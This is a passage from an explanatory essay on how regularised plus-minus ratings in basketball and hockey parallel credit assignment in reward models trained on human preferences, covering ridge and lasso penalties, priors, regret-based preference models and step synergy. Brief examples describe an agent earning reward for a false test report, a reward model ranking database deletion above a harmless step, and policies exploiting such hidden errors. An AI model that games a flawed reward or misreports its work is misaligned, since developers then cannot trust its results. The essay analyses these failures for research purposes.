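One-season APM predicted worse than having no ratings. It had fitted noise in the earlier games, and Sill considered this overfitting a more general problem than the difficulty of separating teammates who play together. The ridge penalty, which grows with the square of each rating, fixed most of the overfitting. It also moved Steve Blake from the 22nd percentile of players to the 73rd, and Delonte West from the 38th to the 87th.

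The test suits a team deciding on a trade, because trades usually close in late February, when the team would have roughly the data Sill's ratings used. But it is much weaker evidence about Blake because, as with the Sedins, moving points between two regular partners hardly changes any prediction. Sill also compared ridge with ordinary APM and the home average, but not with a model that gives each team a single rating. Such a model could predict many games without distinguishing Blake from his teammates, because good teams usually beat bad ones.

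### An even split, whatever the truth

Ridge regression chooses the ratings that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors plus *λ* times the sum of the squared ratings. Sill chose *λ* by splitting the training games into ten parts, predicting each part from the other nine, and keeping the value with the smallest error. Counting each possession as one observation, he got a *λ* of 2,000 for one season.

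Suppose two inputs always occur together, *n* times in all, and are jointly worth 1. Call their estimated values *a* and *b*. Ridge minimises

$$n(1-a-b)^2+\lambda(a^2+b^2)$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives *λa* = *n*(1 − *a* − *b*) and *λb* = *n*(1 − *a* − *b*). The right sides are the same, so *a* and *b* must be equal:

$$a=b=\frac{n}{2n+\lambda}$$

This formula does not include the true division of the credit. In the example of the programming agent that always ran its tests and then reported them, the tests were worth 1 and the report 0. Each step gets a third when *n* equals *λ*, and just under a half with 100 times as much data. The extra data increase the error in the report's reward from 0.33 to almost 0.5.

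Real teammates usually spend some time apart, so ridge regression moves their ratings closer together without making them equal. Macdonald gives a hockey example from the power play, when a penalty leaves the opponents a player short. Pavel Datsyuk spent 90% of his power-play time with Nicklas Lidstrom. Without regularisation, Datsyuk's attacking rating was below zero and Lidstrom's was near 4 goals per 60 minutes. With ridge regression, the ratings are 0.77 and 1.37. Macdonald considers these more sensible because most people regard Datsyuk as an elite attacker. That judgement is probably right, but it rests on Datsyuk's reputation rather than on the goal data.

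Macdonald also found that ridge ratings were usually more consistent from one season to the next, though not for goals conceded while short-handed. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the credit is correct, because two players who share every shift in both seasons would get the same even split each time, even if one contributed more.

Error bars can also fail to reveal the problem. *Lecture 5*, from Deshpande's course, refits the ridge ratings to 500 random resamples of the 2024–25 stints. Shai Gilgeous-Alexander ranks first in the full data but in only 58 of the resamples, and the 95% interval for his rank runs from 1 to about 51. Resampling exposes this noise, but it would give equal ratings every time to two players who were always on the court together. The interval for the difference between them would then have zero width, even though the data cannot show whether one is better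 than the other.

Kharrat, López Peña and McHale (2017), in *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer*, defend the even split. They write that if two central defenders always play together, it is "intuitively correct" to call their contributions identical. This is a reasonable guess, because if each defender's true share lies between 0 and 1, an even split is never off by more than 0.5. But someone could make the same guess without watching a match, so it doesn't help a club that is selling one of the two decide which to keep.

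The lasso, another common penalty, adds up the absolute sizes of the ratings instead of their squares. Only the penalty can decide between the four ways of dividing the programming agent's credit:

| Tests | Report | Ridge penalty (× *λ*) | Lasso penalty (× *λ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Both penalties rule out the last row. Ridge then selects the even split, while the lasso leaves the first three rows tied. In real data, two inputs are seldom exactly identical, and small chance differences break the tie. Kharrat and colleagues point out that the lasso will tend to keep one input and ignore the other. For the agent, that choice could be exactly right or exactly wrong.

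### How a disaster comes to look harmless

Now take an input that occurs without any confusing companions, *n* times, and has a true worth of *w*. Leaving noise aside, ridge gives it

$$a=\frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,w$$

The penalty works like *λ* extra observations in which the input was worth nothing. With *n* = 50 real observations and *λ* = 2,000, the input's estimated worth shrinks to about 2% of what it would be without the penalty.

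Suppose an agent sometimes deletes a customer's database, a step worth −20 that occurs 50 times in the data. With a *λ* of 2,000, its estimated reward is −0.49. A clumsy but harmless step worth −1 that occurs 5,000 times gets −0.71, so the reward model rates deleting the database as the better step. The *λ* of 2,000 comes from basketball, and a reward model would need its own value, but the same reversal can occur whenever a terrible step is rare compared with *λ*.

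Verdicts make this worse, because they reveal little about how bad a terrible step is. Suppose each comparison sets an episode with the bad step against an otherwise identical one without it, and people always reject the first. The Bradley–Terry loss alone would then push the step's reward down forever. If we add half the squared reward as a penalty, the reward settles at −*x*, where

$$\frac{n}{1+e^{x}}=x$$

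This gives −1.2 after 5 comparisons, −2.8 after 50 and −4.7 after 500. The penalty no longer depends on how severe the step is. An annoyance that people have rejected 500 times gets about four times the penalty of a disaster they have rejected 5 times.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows the runaway scores in practice, for reward models that learn from graded verdicts on whole responses. The scores of both chosen and rejected responses went to extreme values without a penalty but stayed bounded with one. Some penalty is therefore hard to avoid, and where the verdicts are nearly unanimous, it partly determines the size of the reward.

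Whether rare inputs end up near zero also depends on whether the program first rescales every input to the same spread, as many do. A player who appears in few stints has an input with little spread, so rescaling weakens the penalty on that player. To a first approximation, everyone then keeps the same share of their rating, however little they play. *Lecture 5* warns strongly against rescaling here, because it shrinks the ratings of regular players too much and those of rarely used players too little.

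*Lasso Multinomial Performance Indicators for in-play Basketball Data* (Damoulaki, Ntzoufras and Pelechrinis, 2024) fitted ridge ratings to 322,852 possessions from the 2021–22 season. Players with less than 200 minutes in the whole season took every place in the top 20. With the lasso, those players took 20% of the top 20 places, and 574 of the 717 players got a defensive rating of exactly zero. Rescaling is one possible cause of the ridge result, though the paper doesn't trace it to that. A reward model with the same fault would underestimate rare disasters less, but it would also give large rewards to rare flukes.

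### What the estimate falls back on

Jacobs notes that the ridge penalty is equivalent to a prior (a belief held before seeing the data) that each player's true rating comes from a bell curve centred on zero. Sill's *λ* of 2,000 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.32 points, which puts about 95% of players within 6 or 7 points of average. Sill found that range intuitively reasonable.

The centre doesn't have to be zero. If *π* is the value the analyst expects for an input and *ȳ* the average worth observed when it occurs alone, the estimate becomes a weighted average:

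$$a=\frac{n\,\bar y+\lambda\,\pi}{n+\lambda}$$

With 50 observations and a *λ* of 2,000, the estimate gives 2% of the weight to the data and 98% to the prior. With 20,000 observations, the data get 91%. If two inputs always occur together, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. The difference comes from the prior, and the same algebra as before gives *a* − *b* = *π*ₐ − *π*_b, however large *n* is.

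Pulling a reward towards a chosen value can help. A developer who centres the reward for deleting a database on −20 gets an estimate close to −20 from 50 examples. Verma and Metcalf's method for dividing verdicts among steps also pulls each step's reward towards a chosen value, which they take from a network's attention. In both cases, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the chosen value.

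Players with few minutes show how hard it is to choose a prior belief. A rating of zero means an average player, but coaches tend to leave weaker players on the bench, so zero is probably too generous to someone who rarely plays. Early APM avoided the problem by treating all such players as one, which *Lecture 5* criticises for assuming that they are all equally good. *Dummy RAPM* (2026) counts how many of them each side has on the court and uses the counts to fit one ridge-penalised rating for all of them, so it still cannot tell them apart.

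Several popular ratings shrink towards a more informative centre built from the box score, which records each player's points, rebounds, steals and so on. In *You Can't Handle The Unregularized Truth*, Phillips published an anonymous analyst's account of how this works. The analyst first finds which box-score statistics go with high ratings over many seasons, then uses them to predict each player's rating, and finally shrinks the current season's ratings towards the predictions. The essay cites a well-known estimate that a steal is worth 9 points. A single steal can't produce 9 points, but players who make many steals also tend to read the game well, and the regression credits the steal with the value of both. A player who gambles for steals and is otherwise careless would still get that credit, especially after playing few minutes, because the prior brings in confounding from other players'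 careers.

*Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* (Petridis and Pelechrinis, 2026) uses priors to rate five-player line-ups. A team uses more than 600 line-ups in a season, and the average line-up plays only about 17 possessions in attack and 17 in defence. The model therefore shrinks each line-up's rating towards the sum of its players' ratings from the season before. Newcomers have no earlier rating, so Petridis and Pelechrinis set theirs by hand to −1 in both attack and defence.

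The method predicted later possessions better than raw line-up ratings did, and its advantage was largest for line-ups with little data. Above several hundred possessions, the raw ratings were almost as good. For line-ups that had never played, the prediction was just the prior, and its error was about 5% lower than the league average's, so a prior can carry useful information. But a mistaken prior would also do the most damage for these line-ups, because there were no possessions to correct the −1 for a brilliant newcomer. Adding up player ratings also assumes that there is no team synergy.

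In a hockey study, Gramacy and colleagues used a lasso penalty, which set most players' effects to exactly zero. These players included Evgeni Malkin and Vincent Lecavalier, who each earned $10 million a year, and Duncan Keith, who earned $9 million. They conclude that some of the best-paid players may not be worth their cost. But their model also has a term for each team, so a zero means that the goal data provide no strong evidence that a player differs from his team's average. A star who is nearly always on the ice with other stars could easily get a zero.

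The results also depend on the strength of the penalty. With a very weak penalty, 98% of players had a non-zero effect, but at a setting of 4 only 36% did. Michel Ouellet, who played little, was rated among the best in the league at settings below 10, but his rating dropped to zero above that. The authors chose 15, the smallest value that removed large effects for players with very little ice time. This is sensible, but it assumes that such players are not stars. The authors prefer to average the ratings over many penalty strengths, which makes the choice less arbitrary but still shrinks the ratings towards zero.

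### Credit that changes after the event

The essay that Phillips published makes a different complaint. When Stephen Curry hits a three-point shot, his share of the credit in a regularised rating depends on every other possession that the players on the court play that season. If his teammates play badly the following month, his share of the credit for that shot goes up. The essay argues that this is absurd for an award meant to honour what happened, and recommends going back to APM without a penalty.

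That remedy would not work, because APM has the same property. Suppose Curry and a teammate share 2,000 possessions with a joint worth of 1, and *λ* is 2,000. Each gets 0.33. The teammate then plays 2,000 possessions without Curry and contributes nothing. Curry's rating rises to 0.40 and the teammate's falls to 0.20, though Curry played in none of the new possessions. Without the penalty, as in APM, the change is much larger, because the first 2,000 possessions don't determine the split and adding the second 2,000 gives Curry the full 1.

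The later games are evidence about the earlier ones, so a good estimate should use them. But the complaint does identify a real confusion between predicting games and crediting players. Sill chose the penalty to predict future games, so the resulting ratings are not necessarily a fair record of who did what. The same is true of a step reward that a developer tunes to predict future verdicts.

### Penalties inside a reward model

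Reward models use several forms of regularisation, often together. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes a typical set-up for simulated robots that combines weight decay, early stopping and the average of four overlapping networks, which the paper calls best practice. Because all three are used together, good results can't be attributed to any one of them.

Weight decay shrinks the network's parameters a little at every update. It would closely resemble ridge regression if the reward model had one parameter for each kind of step. In a neural network, many steps share each parameter, so the shrinkage applies to features of steps. If the test log and the report always appear together, the network can spread the reward over the features of both.

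Early stopping ends training when predictions on held-out verdicts stop improving. With plain gradient descent starting from zero, it has a similar effect to ridge, because the model learns common steps first. Suppose training on a squared-error loss stops when the learned reward for a step with 5,000 examples has reached 90% of its true value. The learned reward for a step with 50 examples has then reached about 2%. Further training would barely improve predictions on the held-out verdicts, because they rarely include the rare step either. Other training algorithms adjust the learning speed for each parameter, so these figures are only a guide.

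Averaging several reward models removes errors that differ between them. If each of *J* models has errors with variance *σ*² and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Averaging ten models with a correlation of 0.5 is only as good as averaging about 1.8 independent models. Afrin and Shihab (2026) also prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the models' scores alone cannot reveal an error they share. If all ten models give the false test report a score of 0.5, they agree just as much whether its true worth is 0.5 or 0. Distinguishing the two cases requires a measurement from outside the ensemble.

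Disagreement between reward models is still a useful warning. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, on top of the same frozen language model. Their scores for the same response typically had a variance of more than 3. That paper and Afrin and Shihab's both cover scores for whole responses, so neither measures how averaging affects the credit given to single steps.

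Smoothness penalties act directly on the steps by discouraging sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, use one because it makes the reward easier for an agent to learn from, and report that it works well in practice. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, use one to fill in rewards from neighbouring moments where the comparisons gave no signal. They compared whole games of capture-the-flag between robot boats but used only a sample of the moments in each game, so the skipped moments got no signal.

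Penalising squared changes in reward between adjacent steps assumes that reward varies smoothly, which suits a boat crossing open water but not a collision. Suppose one step is worth −1 and the steps around it are worth 0. The squared changes add up to 2. Assigning −0.2 to each of five consecutive steps keeps the return at −1 and cuts the penalty to 0.08. The rewards still fit every comparison of whole episodes, but four steps that should be worth 0 now have negative rewards.

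### Measurements of the effect on steps

Few experiments vary a penalty and check the step rewards against known values. Most studies of penalties report results for whole responses. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025), for example, added a lasso-type penalty and raised the share of verdicts predicted correctly by about one percentage point, such as from 68.4% to 69.4% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Nayak and colleagues penalised large and rapidly changing step rewards in their driving experiment and got more successful drives, but they measured the policy and not the rewards.

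*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. An ordinary language reward model's scores before the last token are close to noise. Nikulkov adds two penalties, one on the gap between each score and the final score and one on the gap between neighbouring scores. A token's credit is the change in score, as in return decomposition.

The second penalty adds up the squares of the credits, as a ridge penalty would, but Nikulkov treats the later score as fixed during training, so the penalty moves only the earlier score towards the later one. Suppose half the ways of continuing a response end at +1 and half at −1. The average penalty is then smallest when the earlier score is 0, and the token that decides the outcome keeps its full credit of +1 or −1, whereas a ridge penalty would shrink both credits.

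Nikulkov varied only the second penalty in one series of runs on an 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred response higher.

| Weight of the penalty | Judging whole responses | Judging only the first half of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 53.4% |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 61.1% |
| 1 | 91.9% | 75.5% |
| 3 | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 87.3% | 76.7% |

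A moderate penalty made the early scores far more informative with little loss of accuracy, but a very strong one made both worse. Nikulkov acknowledges that smoothness can conflict with accuracy at tokens that carry a lot of information. The half-response figure has the same weakness as Sill's test, on a smaller scale, because it depends on the total credit in the first half and doesn't change when credit moves from one early token to another.

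Nikulkov made one comparison with labels for single steps. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution, a model trained on final answers with both penalties scored 44.9. The best rival trained on final answers scored 43.2, and a model trained on step labels scored 78.3. The model trained on step labels was nine times as large, so labels don't account for the whole gap. Still, the penalties left most of the problem of locating errors unsolved. The small lead over the rival can't be credited to them alone, because the two methods differ in other ways.

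### When a biased estimate is the better one

Supporters of regularisation can accept nearly all of this. Macdonald acknowledges that ridge regression introduces bias but says the trade-off is usually worthwhile. An unbiased rating that is off by 7 points in a random direction is a poor guide to trading players.

Sill's figures show how good this reply is. They imply a noise level *σ* of about 148 points per 100 possessions for a single possession. Take a player with 500 possessions, and suppose everyone else's rating is known. Without a penalty, the typical error of his rating is 148/√500, or 6.6 points. With *λ* = 2,000, ridge keeps a fifth of both the player's true rating and the noise. If he is truly 3 points above average, the typical error falls to 2.7. If he is truly 12 points above, it rises to 9.7. In general, ridge has the smaller error when the true rating *w* satisfies

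$$|w|<\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}+\frac1n}$$

The limit here is about 8 points. If Sill's prior is right, nearly 99% of players fall within it, so a team that has to rate hundreds of players should use ridge regression.

The remaining 1% may matter most for reward models. A team that underrates one exceptional player loses some games, but a policy can find and repeat a step whose badness the penalty has hidden. Shrinking the rewards of rare steps more than those of common ones also changes the order of the episodes. A uniform shrinkage is mostly harmless, because it keeps that order and a developer can scale the rewards back up.

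Better prediction doesn't guarantee better training either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models. One ranked responses perfectly but gave them nearly equal scores, and training with it worked less well than training with less accurate reward models whose scores varied more. A penalty strong enough to flatten the scores could slow training in the same way, even if it improved accuracy on verdicts.

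To tell whether regularisation corrects the credit or only improves decisions, a developer would need a simulator with known step rewards. The developer would fit several reward models to the same verdicts, changing only the regularisation penalty, and train a policy on each. They would then measure how well each model predicts new verdicts, how closely its advantages match the true ones, and how well its policy does by the true reward. Advantages are a better comparison than raw step rewards because harmless shaping cancels out of them. If a stronger penalty improves the predictions and the policy but leaves the advantages as wrong as before, it has improved decisions without correcting the credit.

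A rougher version of this test is possible in sport. Analysts could repeat Sill's test using only the minutes when regular partners play apart, and compare ridge with a model that has one rating per team. If ridge identifies individual players' contributions, it should outperform the team model in those minutes too. *Measuring individual worker output in a complementary team setting* (Ghimire, Ehrlich and Sanders, 2020) checks individual ratings differently, by testing whether a leading regularised rating is related to the quality of a player's teammates.

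In either test, rare inputs and inseparable pairs need separate scores. Fifty deleted databases would hardly register in an average over a million steps.

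## Are people's verdicts sums of step values?

More data, better comparisons and a well-chosen penalty help to estimate the step rewards only if the equation correctly describes how people compare clips. The Bradley–Terry model on summed rewards assumes that people add up the values of the steps in each clip and compare the totals. But people may judge a clip by something other than the rewards inside it, and the value of one step may depend on whether another step occurs.

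### Judging decisions instead of returns

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every move until it reaches its charger. In one clip it moves two squares towards the charger, and in another, two squares away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split, although nearly everyone would prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues use an example like this to argue that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available.

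Write *V*\*(*s*) for the highest return an agent can still expect from situation *s*, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) for the highest it can expect after taking action *a* there. The regret of a clip *σ* and the log-odds of preferring clip 1 are then

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\bigl[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr],\qquad \log\frac{P}{1-P}=\mathrm{regret}(\sigma^2)-\mathrm{regret}(\sigma^1)$$

Each move away from the charger wastes one move and requires another to undo it, so its regret is 2. The two clips have regrets of 0 and 4, and the model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first.

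The models can also disagree outright. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip equals *V*\* at its start, minus its return, minus *V*\* at its end. Knox and colleagues describe a car speeding towards a wall and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. With made-up numbers:

| Clip | Return | *V*\* at the start | *V*\* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
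| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The summed-reward model predicts that 99% of people would choose the car that is about to crash, because the crash happens after the clip ends and so isn't included in the sum, whereas the regret model predicts that almost nobody would.

This disagreement disappears if both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the episode, and if chance plays no part. Both clips then have the same *V*\* at the start and a *V*\* of zero at the end, so only their returns differ. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore have people compare whole episodes in their reward-repair method. However, whole episodes are worse than short clips for separating neighbouring steps.

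### A delivery game with known rewards

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people who knew the true rewards. Workers recruited online steered a delivery van around practice maps and learned the rewards. They gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for each move, depending on the road. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 verdicts from 50 people.

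On held-out verdicts, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the two models typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 54% and 57%, so the regret model describes the verdicts better but still leaves a lot unexplained. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under either model.

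A more direct test used only pairs of clips with the same difference in return. People still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. The summed-reward model has no term that could explain this.

The regret model also led to near-optimal driving policies more often than the summed-reward model when trained on small sets of verdicts, though both always did with large sets. However, Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help the summed-reward model, and without it that model's policies did worse than random driving.

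The game is an unusually controlled setting, because everyone had learned the same rewards and nothing happened by chance. But a person judging an agent's work in an unfamiliar field may have little idea what the best available action was.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

The regret model also adds up one number per step, so if people choose by regret, the usual model will still fit their choices. But the fitted number for each step will be its optimal advantage, *Q*\* − *V*\*, which is zero for the best action in each situation and negative for every other action.

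In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a developer trains a policy on a learned advantage as if it were a reward. If the advantage is learned perfectly, this does no harm, because using it changes the true reward without changing which policy is best. It is also easier to learn from, because the agent can find the best action by comparing the advantages of its immediate options, without looking further ahead. They suggest that this explains why the summed-reward model works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

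In practice, fitted values have errors. Like a constant added to every reward, these errors can change whether the agent prolongs the episode or ends it. If the best action in every situation gets slightly more than 0, going in circles earns more reward than finishing. If it gets slightly less, the agent ends the episode as soon as it can.

Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. They compared policies that maximised the sum of the learned numbers with policies that took the action with the highest number. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the difference went in the direction they had predicted from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total. Adding clips that continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward for every step after the end, moved the best action's number closer to zero but didn't remove the bias.

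An advantage also goes out of date more easily than a reward. Suppose people watch a delivery van take a long detour around a bridge that is open to traffic, and judge the detour a mistake. If the bridge later closes, the detour becomes the best route. A reward of −1 per move is still correct, but the learned advantage still penalises the detour.

### What the judge expects to happen next

The regret model assumes that people know the environment well enough to recognise the best action. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) show in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* how a false belief can distort the inferred reward. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right quickly, but wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot heads left. A learner that applies the regret model to the true grid can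 explain this choice only by assigning value to the left edge itself.

They propose scoring a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of its rewards plus the value the person expects to follow:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

Here *V* is the person's own estimate, right or wrong, and the learner fits it along with *r*. In the treasure example, the false belief goes into *V*, and *r* still assigns the reward to the treasure. *r* then provably expresses the person's goals, provided a reward function can express them at all and the choices fit some consistent picture of the future.

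People usually prefer a chess clip in which the player captures the queen, but only because they expect the capture to lead to a win. A summed-reward model would reward the capture itself. The bootstrapped model can put the expectation of a win into *V* and reserve the reward for winning. *SP3O* (2026) falls between the summed-reward and regret models. It uses a version of the Q-function that requires less knowledge of the environment than regret does.

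### Training people to match the equation

Another response is to influence people to judge clips the way the preference model assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Showing each clip's return or regret next to it moved people's verdicts towards the model based on that quantity. Showing these values isn't possible in practice, because it requires knowing the true reward.

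Training people to calculate one of the two numbers also worked, with ten people in each group. But the verdicts of people trained to add up rewards produced comparatively poor reward functions, even though they fitted the summed-reward model better than untrained people's verdicts did. The paper attributes this to the information that summing rewards leaves out, such as the constant that equal-length comparisons can't determine.

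The training carried over only partly to a new game with a spaceship. People trained on returns still moved towards the summed-reward model, while those trained on regret showed no significant change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate. There may also have been little left to change, because untrained people in the new game already matched the regret model better than the trained people matched the summed-reward model.

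The easiest change is to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" brought people's choices closer to summed rewards, a small but statistically significant effect. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. These results are tentative because each group had only nine people, but the wording of the question appears to affect what a step reward measures.

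### The worst moment and the last one

Regret and bootstrapped return still treat a verdict as a sum with some extra terms, but one experiment suggests that people sometimes don't add at all. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked 32 students to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of them chose the longer one.

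The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus more. If every painful second has a negative value, adding more of them lowers the sum. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people judge a remembered episode mostly by its worst and last moments and pay little attention to its length.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would give the 30 extra seconds a total reward of +0.79, the natural log of the 2.2-to-1 odds implied by 22 choices out of 32. The model would predict the choices correctly, but a policy trained on it would prolong mild pain.

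This is only indirect evidence about reward models. The students were remembering their own pain and had no clock. Someone comparing two robot clips feels no pain, can often replay them, and may see how long each one is. A good ending can also be a sound reason to prefer a clip, because it often shows that the task succeeded. Developers could test their judges by adding a stretch to the end of a bad clip that is still bad, but slightly less so. If the judges prefer the longer version, they are not adding up the values of the steps.

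People may also be unable to compare two episodes. Suppose someone can't choose between a fast, risky drive and a slow, safe one. A second slow drive is just as safe but takes a minute longer. The person clearly prefers the first slow drive to the second, but still can't choose between the second and the fast drive. If we treat "can't choose" as a tie, both slow drives must have the same score as the fast drive, and therefore as each other. That contradicts the preference for the shorter slow drive, so no single score per drive fits all three answers.

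Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, therefore let people answer that two episodes are incomparable. They also give each episode a separate score for each objective, such as speed and safety. Most developers discard such answers, as Knox and colleagues did with "can't tell". Keeping them makes fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a convex loss, so training can end with a poor fit.

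### Two steps that are worthless apart

Even a judge who cares only about results can produce verdicts that no simple sum fits. To open a locked door, a robot has to turn the key and push. Either step alone achieves nothing, and the open door is worth 2. Suppose people compare every pair of the four possible episodes equally often, and we fit one reward for turning the key and one for pushing:

| Steps taken | True value | Return under the fitted sum |
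|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Turns the key only | 0 | 0.87 |
| Pushes only | 0 | 0.87 |
| Both | 2 | 1.74 |

The fit gives each step a value of 0.87, although neither step is worth anything without the other. It predicts that people will prefer turning the key to doing nothing 70% of the time, when they would choose each half the time, and collecting more verdicts would not correct this.

The error matters when the steps carry different penalties. If the penalty is 0.1 for turning the key and 1 for pushing the heavy door, doing both is really worth 0.9 and is the best choice. Under the fitted rewards, turning the key and stopping earns 0.77, while doing both earns only 0.64, so a policy trained on them would unlock the door but not open it.

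The fitted credit also depends on what else the robot tends to do. Suppose it makes the two choices independently, turning the key in half of the episodes and pushing in 90%. A least-squares fit to the true totals, with a free constant, gives the key 90% of the door's value and the push 50%. The key gets more because the robot usually pushes in the episodes where it turns the key, but turns the key in only half of the episodes where it pushes.

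Two kinds of comparison are enough to detect the problem. The first compares an episode containing both steps with one containing only the key, and the second compares an episode containing only the push with one containing neither step. The episodes in each pair differ only by the push, so if verdicts were sums of step values, the log-odds of choosing the episode with the push would be the same in both comparisons. In this example, people choose that episode 88% of the time in the first comparison and 50% in the second. About 50 verdicts on each comparison would show the difference clearly.

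Including the lock's state in the reward model's input fixes this. The model can then give 2 for pushing an unlocked door and 0 for everything else, and the sum is exact. Turning the key gets no reward directly, but a policy that maximizes total reward still turns it. So the sum itself is not necessarily the problem. It fails here because the reward model's input is the same for both pushes, which could happen if that input is only a camera image of a closed door.

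### Synergy in basketball

Adjusted plus-minus also assumes that a player is worth the same whoever else is on the court. Josephs and Upton (2024), in *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus*, point out that two players who excel only as a pair may both get average ratings.

The obvious correction is to add a term for each pair of players, but a roster of 15 has 105 pairs and 455 trios, many of which rarely play together. Josephs and Upton illustrate this with an invented team of five that uses five three-player line-ups. Player A is always on the court with player B. Ordinary regression rates A at 2 and B at 0. With a term for each pair and a ridge penalty, A and B get almost the same rating, 0.254 and 0.253. This model has 15 coefficients but only five results to fit, so the division of credit depends mostly on the penalty.

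The hypergraph method keeps one rating per player and adds the combined results of every smaller group to the data. For example, one entry could be that players A and B outscored their opponents by 5 points in the 7 minutes they played together. This avoids a rapid growth in the number of coefficients, but the prediction for a pair is still the sum of the two players' ratings.

Ghimire and colleagues looked for synergy in the published ratings of 810 NBA players over six seasons. Many players change teams, so the researchers could compare the same player's rating with better and worse teammates. A player's rating rose by 0.17 points for each one-point increase in his teammates' average rating, whereas teammates would make no difference if the ratings isolated individual contributions. A second method, which used the teammates' ratings from the previous season, estimated the increase at 0.66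 points.

They interpret this as good players making their teammates better. The ridge penalty in these ratings could also explain it, because the penalty moves credit between regular partners and would raise the rating of anyone who joins a strong team. The equation for the higher estimate also has no term for each player's usual level, so that estimate may partly reflect good players joining good teams. The result is good evidence that the ratings depend on teammates, but weaker evidence about why they do.

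Grassetti, Lambardi di San Miniato and Mameli (2026), in *Revisiting player contributions in regularized adjusted plus-minus models*, measured synergy more directly. They modelled each line-up's performance as the sum of its players' contributions plus an adjustment for that combination, and fitted the model separately to each of 21 NBA seasons. The typical adjustment fell from about 4 points per 100 possessions in 2002–03 to about 1 in 2022–23, and they conclude that the performance of a modern NBA line-up is essentially the sum of its players' contributions. In the European league in 2018–19, the typical adjustment was about 6.

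These figures are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from almost zero to 3.7 points for 2022–23, and from 0.7 to 12 for Europe. Coaches also avoid combinations that play badly together, so the data contain fewer of them. Still, a simple sum seems to describe today's NBA fairly well, which helps explain why regularised ratings predict games.

That is only mildly reassuring about reward models, because NBA players are all skilled professionals who can do something useful in almost any line-up. But the steps of a plan often depend on each other, as the key and the push do, because later steps use what earlier ones produced.

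### When every step has to succeed

A long proof is an extreme case, since one false step can make it worthless. Ren and Xie study such tasks by multiplying the step rewards instead of adding them. Each step scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the episode scores 1 only if every step succeeds:

$$R(\tau)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}r_h(s_h,a_h)$$

They prove that learning from a fixed record of such results can take on the order of 2^*H* episodes, even if the environment is deterministic and the record covers every relevant action well. They had earlier shown that for sums, the number grows only as a power of *H*.

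For example, suppose a combination lock has 20 two-position switches, and the recorded policy sets them at random. If each result gives the number of correct switches, a few dozen attempts are enough to work out the combination. If each result shows only whether the lock opened, every failure looks the same, whether one switch was wrong or all of them were, and only about one attempt in a million succeeds. Verdicts don't help, because a person who sees that the lock stayed shut both times has no reason to prefer either attempt.

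The theorem describes the worst case, and a capable agent is usually in a much better position. If it gets each of the 20 steps right 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 12% of its attempts, and each success shows a complete set of correct steps. Ren and Xie also identify conditions that keep the number of episodes manageable. Roughly, differences between step rewards must remain visible in the final result. Partial credit makes them visible. If one proof goes wrong on its last line and another on its first, a judge who scores them differently gives the learner much more information than a judge who marks both as failures.

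### Scoring the whole episode

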